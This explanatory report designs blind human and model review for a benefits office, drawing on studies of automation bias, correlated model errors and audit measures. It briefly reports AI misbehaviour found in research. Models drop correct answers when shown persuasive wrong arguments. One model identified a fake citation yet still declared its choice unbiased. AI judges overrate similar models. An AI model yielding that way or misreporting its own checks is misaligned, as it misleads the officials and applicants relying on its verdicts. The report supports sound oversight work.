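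A well-written argument can mislead a model in the same way. In *Who Flips?* by Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), seven models wrote arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Each model then answered the questions in a new session, and whenever it was right, the researchers showed it one of its own arguments for a wrong option. The models dropped between 17.5% and 97.3% of their right answers, with GPT-5.1 dropping 23.4%. Telling the models that the argument was their own raised the average share of dropped answers by seven percentage points.

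This is close to what would happen if an office asked a model to argue against its verdict and then decide again. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes, which may have made the models easier to mislead. They also started only from right answers, so they didn't measure how many errors a good counter-argument would fix.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a better result for self-critique in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. Three models chose between two answers, checked their choice for a bias the researchers named, such as a preference for longer answers, and then decided again. This improved performance in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias, by up to 15 percentage points.

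The models did worst on authority bias, which the researchers tested by adding invented citations to the wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong answer in 106 of 500 cases. Self-critique fixed 28 of these. The model often identified the citation as fake but still passed its choice as unbiased. A warning about authority bias before the first judgment fixed 62 and, judging by the accuracy figures, turned only about three right choices into wrong ones. A known bias is therefore worth mentioning in the first prompt.

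Yin's test conditions were favourable. In the three sets of questions that the researchers built, the misleading feature always accompanied the wrong answer, so a judge could improve just by distrusting citations, confident wording or neat formatting. In real files, though, an official letter is usually genuine. The researchers also told the model which bias to look for in its critique. When they asked only about "any systematic bias", accuracy on the authority questions rose from 78.8% to 80.8%, compared with 84.4% when they named the bias.

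Models can correct their errors, but mainly when the prompt supplies the missing evidence or names the specific mistake. A challenge that does neither mostly tests how firmly a model sticks to its answers.

### A procedure with three calls

An office can apply these findings by splitting the review into separate calls to the model, each with a fresh context. For the housing file, the prompts could look like this:

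| Call | What the model receives | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Judge | Rules and full file | "Does this applicant qualify for housing support? Check every condition, and every step required before a refusal. Answer 'qualifies', 'does not qualify' or 'cannot decide', with your confidence from 1 to 7 and the pages that decided it." |
| 2. Compare | Rules, full file and two assessments, marked A and B | "What exactly do these assessments disagree about? Quote the passage that settles it and give the correct verdict. If nothing in the file settles it, answer 'cannot decide'." |
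| 3. Argue against | Rules, full file and the verdict from call 2 | "Give the best reason why this verdict may be wrong, with a quotation and page number. If you find none, write 'none found' and list the pages you checked." |

The software saves the first verdict, the prompt, and the model version before it makes the second call. This record serves the same purpose as the official's locked entry.

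In the second call, the two assessments are the recommendation and the saved verdict, labeled A and B to hide which is which. In Yin's tests, it made almost no difference whether a critique prompt described the earlier judgment as the model's own or another model's, but the models in Nikeghbal's tests yielded more often to arguments marked as their own. Neutral labels avoid this possible effect and take no extra work.

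The order of the two assessments can also affect the verdict. When Yin and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the same answer 87% of the time. The office can run the second call in both orders and treat a changed verdict as "cannot decide".

The third call produces an argument and does not change the verdict. If the assessments differed, the software can make this call twice, once against each, so that neither argument influences the other. It can also check that the quoted words appear on the cited page. In the housing case, a useful reply would quote the letter on page 31 or the deposit on page 12.

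If the quotation is genuine and bears on the verdict, a person should read the page and decide. The office shouldn't give the argument back to the same model and accept its new answer, because Nikeghbal's models often gave up correct answers after reading an argument for a wrong one. None of these studies tested the whole procedure, so an office would have to try it on settled files first.

### Why two copies of a model are not two reviewers

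Dual blind review with two copies of one model would be cheap, but the copies have the same training and the same gaps in knowledge. If one interprets the rules as counting every euro in an account, the other almost certainly will too. Because a model's output varies between runs, a second copy can catch an occasional slip, but not a mistake the model makes every time. In Tran's experiment, starting a new conversation, which is in effect asking a second copy, fixed none of the 81 stubborn errors.

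Asking for several opinions in a single call is no better. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) had models give five weighted estimates instead of one. Of 45 planned tests, 11 confirmed the predicted effect. Only one of those effects was large enough to matter by the study's own standard, and in that case error increased.

Models from different companies make more independent errors than two copies of the same model, but they still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same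 underlying design agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, their remaining errors therefore tend to overlap more.

Consistency doesn't rule out a shared error either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers to hard science questions with high confidence. The test was exploratory and used only 46 questions.

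In a benefits office with two possible verdicts, the value of a second reviewer depends on how often both reviewers get the same files wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasts on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people.

Those figures probably exaggerate the problem for a review office, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens, and because the human range comes from other research. Still, a higher correlation makes a second reviewer less useful. In the earlier example of two officials with error rates of 20%, the second was right on about 11 of the first one's 20 errors when the correlation was 0.3. At 0.77, the second would be right on fewer than four.

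Shared errors also make a model too generous when it judges similar models. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company, because they marked as correct any wrong answer they would also have given. Researchers often call this self-preference, but hiding the answering model's name wouldn't fix it, because the judge agrees with the answer's content. In a review office, the reviewing model should come from a different family than the recommending model.

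Choosing AI reviewers that write differently can do more to avoid shared errors than choosing different brands. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how alike 38 models were by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts. Texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. The paper then compared this similarity with how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, after correcting for chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the most similar fifth of pairs scored 0.17 and the least similar fifth 0.09. When similarity was measured by the meaning of the texts instead, both groups scored 0.14.

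Even the least similar pairs of models shared more errors than expected by chance. An office with enough settled files can skip the compression and run each candidate model on those files, then pick an accurate one whose errors overlap least with the recommending model's.

### Pairing a model with a person

A person and a model may make a better pair than two models. In tests of the hybrid confirmation tree, a machine usually added a more independent opinion than another person did. In practice, the degree of independence depends on the model's job.

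Researchers who write systematic reviews face the same choice when they extract data, which can take more than six hours per article. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, Macnamara discusses a 2025 test by Jansen and colleagues in which eight language models took less than an hour in total to do extraction work that would have taken a person an estimated 6,500 hours. The models' accuracy ranged from high to low depending on what they extracted, and combining several models worked better than using one.

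Jansen and colleagues suggest three roles for a model, which would look like this in a benefits office:

| Role | What the model does with the housing file | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Finds and highlights passages for the official | She overlooks the letter if the model did |
| Independent second coder | Records its own verdict without seeing hers | Its independence may be only apparent |
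| Judge | Reads two verdicts and chooses between them | It may share an error with one of them, or favour whichever comes first |

When a model works as an assistant, the reviewer sees its highlights before making a first judgment, so that judgment is not independent. Macnamara still expects people to defer less to an "assistant" than to a "second coder" or "judge", because the last two titles imply more authority. Nobody has tested this. She proposes randomly assigning trained researchers to work with a model in one of the three roles or without a model, then comparing their errors.

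The role of second coder fits dual blind review best. Jansen's team suggests bringing in another person only when the first person disagrees with most of the models, which is close to the hybrid confirmation tree. Macnamara points out that this arrangement can fail if the first coder also writes the model's instructions. If the coder keeps rewording the prompt after seeing where the model disagrees with her, the model may end up agreeing because the prompt now contains her own interpretation.

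In the hybrid confirmation tree example, the official and the model disagree on 29 of every 100 files when they work independently, and those disagreements expose 17 of her 20 errors. If she adjusts the prompt until the model agrees with her on 98 files, only two files can reach a colleague. The agreement rate would look excellent, but at least 18 of her errors would pass as confirmed.

To prevent this, someone other than the reviewing official should write the prompt, test it against settled files and finalize it before live work begins. Macnamara similarly advises researchers to define in advance what they want to extract and to keep returning to those definitions.

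The person who settles disagreements also needs practice with ordinary cases. Macnamara argues that a coder who sees only the occasional disputed article never learns the quirks that turn up across a body of research. Similarly, an official who handles only disputed files may not know where back payments usually appear, so the official should also review a regular share of ordinary files.

A model may also work from less evidence than a careful person would. Macnamara notes that a thorough researcher checks an article's supplements and earlier versions, while a model that receives only the main document can seem to have covered everything. If the office stores letters separately and sends the model only bank statements, the model can't find the exemption.

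A model can also find the right passage and misjudge it. Macnamara cites a 2024 study by Lai and colleagues in which two models assessed clinical trials for possible bias. In 57% of their errors, the model had found the relevant evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. An official who checks a model's page references therefore has to read the page and judge it herself, not just confirm that the quotation is there.

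## Choosing the cases and auditing the reviews

Two blind readings of the housing file take 54 minutes, and few offices could spend that long on every application. So an office has to decide which review steps each file gets, then check whether its reviews catch errors.

### When a review is worth the time

Suppose the model's recommended refusals are wrong in a share w of files of a certain kind, and each official is right with probability p. The office uses the hybrid confirmation tree, so a second official decides whenever the first disagrees with the model. If all errors are unrelated, a wrong refusal is overturned only when both officials are right, and a right one only when both are wrong. If a wrong refusal does k times as much harm as a wrong approval, the review does more good than harm when:

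k·w·p² > (1 − w)(1 − p)²

The table uses invented error rates for three kinds of file, officials who are right 80% of the time, and 27 minutes a reading.

| 100 recommended refusals | Model wrong | Hours of reading | Wrong refusals prevented | Wrong approvals added | Hours per wrong refusal prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut | 1 | 54 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 85 |
| Ordinary | 10 | 57 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 9 |
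| Doubtful | 25 | 61 | 16.0 | 3.0 | 4 |

The same work prevents 25 times as many wrong refusals in the doubtful files as in the clear-cut ones, where it adds more errors than it removes. If both kinds of error do equal harm, officials need to be right more than 91% of the time to improve on the model in clear-cut files, but only 63% of the time in doubtful ones. If a wrong refusal does ten times as much harm, the figure for clear-cut files falls to 76%. Officials probably find clear-cut files easier too, so the table may understate the value of reviewing them.

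The office should sort files by where it has found errors before, not only by the model's confidence. For example, if it has found errors in files with a recent payment from another benefit, it could put such files in the doubtful group.

### A trial in which readers saw the AI's marks

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of this kind of allocation, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the scores, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans.

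| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in cancers caught at screening is statistically significant. The difference in cancers found between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial showed what it was designed to show, that the AI-supported rate was no more than 20% higher.

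Good results therefore don't always require blinding. In ordinary screening, an AI's help with the cancers it finds can outweigh the harm it does with those it misses. Experienced readers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues did miss many more cancers when the AI had failed to flag them, but the researchers had deliberately included many such cancers.

The trial compared two complete ways of working, so it can't show whether the Swedish radiologists would have done even better by judging first. Another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept radiologists blind to the AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the AI as an independent third reader. Examinations above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected them. This arrangement also worked better than conventional reading. Neither study compared the two arrangements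 directly.

### Giving a case to the AI or the person alone

An office could also have either the AI or a person decide a case alone. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) studies when this is best. In its experiment, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers took the average opinion of five chest specialists as the right answer.

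The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions moved their estimates closer to its own but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

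To find out why the predictions didn't help more, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined them with their own reading:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from own reading)

Someone who combined the two correctly would have b and d both equal to 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.87 for d, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, and the AI provides independent evidence that should multiply the odds by six. The probability should rise to 60%, but with these weights, and ignoring a constant in the model, it rises only to about 32%.

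The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image. If a radiologist has already noticed a shadow, a prediction based on the same shadow adds little. Counting the shadow twice can push the estimate in the wrong direction, which helps explain why uncertain predictions did harm. A benefits official could make the same mistake by treating the model's refusal as new evidence when it is based on an account total the official has already considered.

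Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction. The best choice minimises:

(cost of a missed diagnosis × expected errors) + cost of the radiologist's time

Expected errors here are measured in missed diagnoses, and a false alarm counts as about half of one. A radiologist costs about $10 per case, with or without AI, and the AI is free. For one common abnormality, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis costs far more, radiologists should take part in about half the cases and decide most of those without seeing the AI's prediction.

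These shares depend on an AI from 2019 that saw only the image. With a better AI, fewer cases would probably go to radiologists, and they would lose one of their advantages if the AI could read the clinical history. The researchers also did not test the hybrid confirmation tree, which uses the opinions of both the radiologist and the AI without asking the radiologist to combine them.

The finding about the clinical history is the most useful one for the housing office. If the model reads account totals but not letters, an official can add the most on files with relevant letters.

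### A warning as a cheaper measure

For files that don't justify a full review, the office could let officials see the recommendation immediately but warn them that it may be wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such warnings in three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. Participants classified images of fictional tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same mix of colours.

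The table shows how often participants misclassified those ten samples while the AI was on. The figures for the second experiment combine two similar groups.

| Experiment | Participants | No warning | Warning | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 175 students | 29% | 13% | – |
| General warning about errors and bias | 198 online | about 30% | 17% | – |
| Same general warning, repeated | 243 online | 35% | 32% | 4% |

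In the first experiment, another group read that 80% of the recommendations were correct. This group made errors on 20% of these samples and did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

When the researchers repeated the second experiment, the warning's benefit almost disappeared and was not significant. Even with a warning, people who had the AI made eight times as many errors as people who did not. The task was easy enough that they could have ignored the AI and been right almost every time.

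The AI's influence also lasted after the researchers switched it off. In the third experiment, people who had used it without a warning then misclassified 24% of the same kind of sample. Those who had received the warning misclassified 15%, and those who had never used the AI misclassified 6%. Only the difference between 24% and 6% was clearly significant. An official who has worked with a model could likewise repeat its errors in a locked first judgment.

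A warning takes almost no effort to add, and in the first experiment it did not noticeably increase errors where the AI was right. It is worth including in a quick check, but it does not replace an independent reading.

### A monthly budget

Suppose the benefits office has 190 hours a month to review 300 recommended refusals: 50 doubtful, 100 ordinary and 150 clear-cut. Two blind readings of every refusal would take 270 hours, even before the office settled any disagreements. The office could instead divide its time like this:

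| Files | Steps | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50 doubtful refusals | Two blind readings each, and a third person for about 8 files | 49 |
| 100 ordinary refusals | First judgment, with a tie-breaker for about 26 | 57 |
| 20 clear-cut refusals, chosen at random | First judgment, with a tie-breaker for about 4 | 11 |
| 130 other clear-cut refusals | Five-minute check with the recommendation in view and a warning | 11 |
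| 85 recommended approvals, chosen at random | First judgment, with a tie-breaker for about 22 | 48 |
| About 70 disagreements with the model | Six minutes to explain each one after the reveal | 7 |
| 12 files with seeded errors | First judgment and reveal | 7 |
| Total | | 190 |

The approvals take a quarter of the budget, but they keep the first judgments blind and also catch some wrong approvals.

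The random sample of clear-cut refusals is there in case the office has sorted files badly. Without it, the office might not learn that a rule change had made a "clear-cut" group unreliable, since a five-minute check is unlikely to find a letter on page 31. If the sample turns up more than the occasional wrong refusal, that group should get a fuller review.

An office with less time should drop the lowest-priority items on the list first. Here, first judgments take about nine hours per wrong refusal prevented when used on ordinary refusals, and about four when used on doubtful ones. The added blind reading of doubtful files where the first official and the model agree takes about 15 hours and exposes two more errors, or about seven hours per error. All of these are better uses of time than reviewing another clear-cut file.

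### What the law requires and what regulators advise

The law limits some offices' choices. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the companies that develop high-risk AI systems (providers) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and disregard or override their output. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems (deployers) to assign this oversight to competent people.

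Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain that providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency. They note that the provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training and much else that contributes to the bias. They also worry that providers will just display a notice to meet this duty. Vicente and Matute's third experiment suggests that a notice alone might do little.

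The Act requires review by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. The article does not require dual blind review, since both people can know that the system has proposed a match.

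An amendment published in July 2026 postponed these duties. According to the law firm DLA Piper, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics and access to essential services. The housing model would probably fall into the second category. The duties apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is a regulated product or part of one.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, went further in its May 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for those institutions, not a test of legal compliance.

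| | AI Act, Article 14 | EDPS checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, applying from the dates above | Advice |
| More than one reviewer | For remote biometric identification | For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights |
| Independence | Two people verify separately | Reviewers oversee the decision independently |
| Disagreements | No tie-break rule | Documented tie-breaker, with escalation if necessary |
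| Seeded errors | Not required | Regular tests, if they harm nobody |

The checklist also recommends showing reviewers the system's confidence score and a plain-language summary of its reasoning. An office that uses independent-first assessment can follow this advice, but only after the reviewer's first entry is locked. Neither document requires the reviewer to judge before seeing the recommendation.

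### What to record

An audit needs more than the final decision. For every file, the office should keep the locked first verdict, the recommendation, the final verdict, any blind second verdict and the times at which reviewers opened and locked their entries. It can then calculate:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Override rate | Final verdicts that differ from the recommendation ÷ all reviewed files |
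| Switching towards right advice | Changes to the recommendation ÷ files where the first verdict was wrong and the recommendation right |
| Switching towards wrong advice | Changes to the recommendation ÷ files where the first verdict was right and the recommendation wrong |
| Agreement between reviewers | Matching blind verdicts ÷ files with two blind verdicts |
| Catch rate | Seeded errors rejected in the final verdict ÷ all seeded errors |
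| Time per case | Minutes from opening the file to locking the first entry, and from the reveal to locking the second |

To calculate the switching rates, the office needs to know the right answers. It can find them by having experienced officials re-examine a random sample of files, including ones where everyone agreed. Appeals are a poor substitute, because applicants who were wrongly approved don't appeal and many who were wrongly refused may not either. The EDPS suggests sampling a fixed share of the logs, such as 10%, and including both positive and negative decisions.

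### Two offices with the same override rate

Managers often look at the override rate because it is the easiest measure to calculate. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 recommended refusals, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Officials in each office override 50.

| | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong refusals overridden (of 100) | 40 | 10 |
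| Right refusals overridden (of 900) | 10 | 40 |
| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 930 | 870 |

The model is right 900 times. North's reviewers improve on that, but South's do worse, so South's office would be more accurate if its reviewers approved every recommendation without reading it.

Seeded errors can reveal this without anyone re-examining 2,000 files. If each office adds 50 and its reviewers catch them at the same rate as real errors, North will catch about 20 and South about 5. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large.

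The first verdicts can then show what has gone wrong in South. If its officials first wrote "qualifies" on 60 of the 100 wrongly refused files but kept that verdict on only 10, they are deferring to the model once they see its verdict. If they first wrote "qualifies" on only 12, they are missing the evidence before they see the model's verdict, and need training or more time.

### How to seed errors

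The safest way to seed an error is to take a file that the office settled long ago, remove anything that shows the outcome, and attach a wrong recommendation. The official reviews it like any other file, but the software never sends out the decision. Officials should know that the office does this, but not which files it uses.

The share of errors that reviewers catch depends heavily on which kinds of error are chosen. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online participants to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted several kinds of error. Participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for which emissions count.

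The housing refusal is an error of this last kind, since the account total is correct and the mistake is counting an exempt payment. An office that seeded only mistyped totals could report a catch rate of 80% while missing most refusals like this one. The office should base its seeded errors on mistakes found in real files, including wrong approvals and missing steps such as the request for documents.

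Officials can raise their catch rate by rejecting more recommendations, so the office should report that rate alongside how often they reject correct recommendations on similar files. Seeding too many errors could also make officials unusually suspicious, so the test would no longer reflect ordinary work.

The results are more reliable for an office than for one official. Twelve seeded errors a month make 144 a year, or 24 for each of six officials. An official who catches 17 of 24 has a catch rate of 71%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 85%.

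### What RisCanvi's override rate can prove

Override rates are hard to interpret, as the example of RisCanvi, the risk assessment tool used in Catalan prisons, shows. Agudo and colleagues report that its users disagreed with it in 3.2% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes a prison official who gives a similar figure, saying that the final result matches the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more".

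The Eticas Foundation suggests that officials seem to accept the algorithm's assessment by default. That may be right, but other explanations also fit the figure. Prison staff interview each prisoner and enter the risk factors themselves, so the estimate already reflects their judgments. Officials may also be reluctant to disagree because a second person must validate any change. Or they might have reached the same conclusions without the tool.

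Some indirect evidence weighs against this last explanation. ICREA's *Carlos Castillo Ocaranza*, a profile of a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, describes the tool as about as accurate as human experts but more lenient than prison officials. If officials would assign higher risks on their own, they should disagree with the tool more than 3.2% of the time. But the profile doesn't specify whether the difference concerns risk levels or decisions about release.

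A low override rate can show that reviewers are correcting few errors. *Informe Tiresias* (2024), Dribia Data Research's audit of the algorithm, tested the algorithm's full assessment for violent reoffending. Of the prisoners who later reoffended violently, 72% had not received a "high risk" label, while 10% of those who did not reoffend had received one. If 5% of prisoners reoffend, roughly the rate in the audit, the label would fail to match the outcome for about 130 of every 1,000 prisoners. Officials who change 32 of those 1,000 estimates could correct at most a quarter of the mismatches.

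Most of those mismatches may not be mistakes that an official could have spotted. Some prisoners with a 10% risk of reoffending will reoffend, even when the estimate is right. The audit examined only the algorithm, so it cannot show whether users' changes improved the estimates.

The override rate also leaves out everyone the tool never assessed. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, either because they had never been assessed or because their last assessment was more than six months old. Reviewing estimates more carefully would not have helped in these cases.

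The prison service could test whether RisCanvi sways its users by asking officials, in a random sample of cases, to record their own judgment of the risk level before they see the tool's estimate. If officials disagreed with the tool in 20% of these cases before seeing its estimate but in only 3% afterward, the tool would be changing many of their judgments. The service would still need data on later outcomes to learn whether those changes were improvements.

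### Who checks carefully

Beck and colleagues also looked for what distinguishes careful reviewers. At least a week before the task, 1,230 of their participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. These attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. People who were more sceptical of AI rejected more correct suggestions, but they also accepted fewer wrong ones and were more accurate overall.

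Suspicion helped here because four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong. With a model that is right nine times out of ten, the same suspicion could cause more errors than it prevented, so this result doesn't show that an office should recruit sceptics.

Other measures made less difference than the researchers expected. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all incorrect didn't matter either. Time spent on the task had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants, slower people did catch more errors, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. An office therefore shouldn't assume that a slow review was careful.

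Some participants had to enter the correct figure on the form whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. This supports asking officials to write the same amount whether they accept or reject a recommendation.

Beck and colleagues also warn against measuring quality by agreement between reviewers who have all seen the same suggestion, because the suggestion may have led them to the same mistake. The office should therefore calculate agreement only from blind first verdicts.
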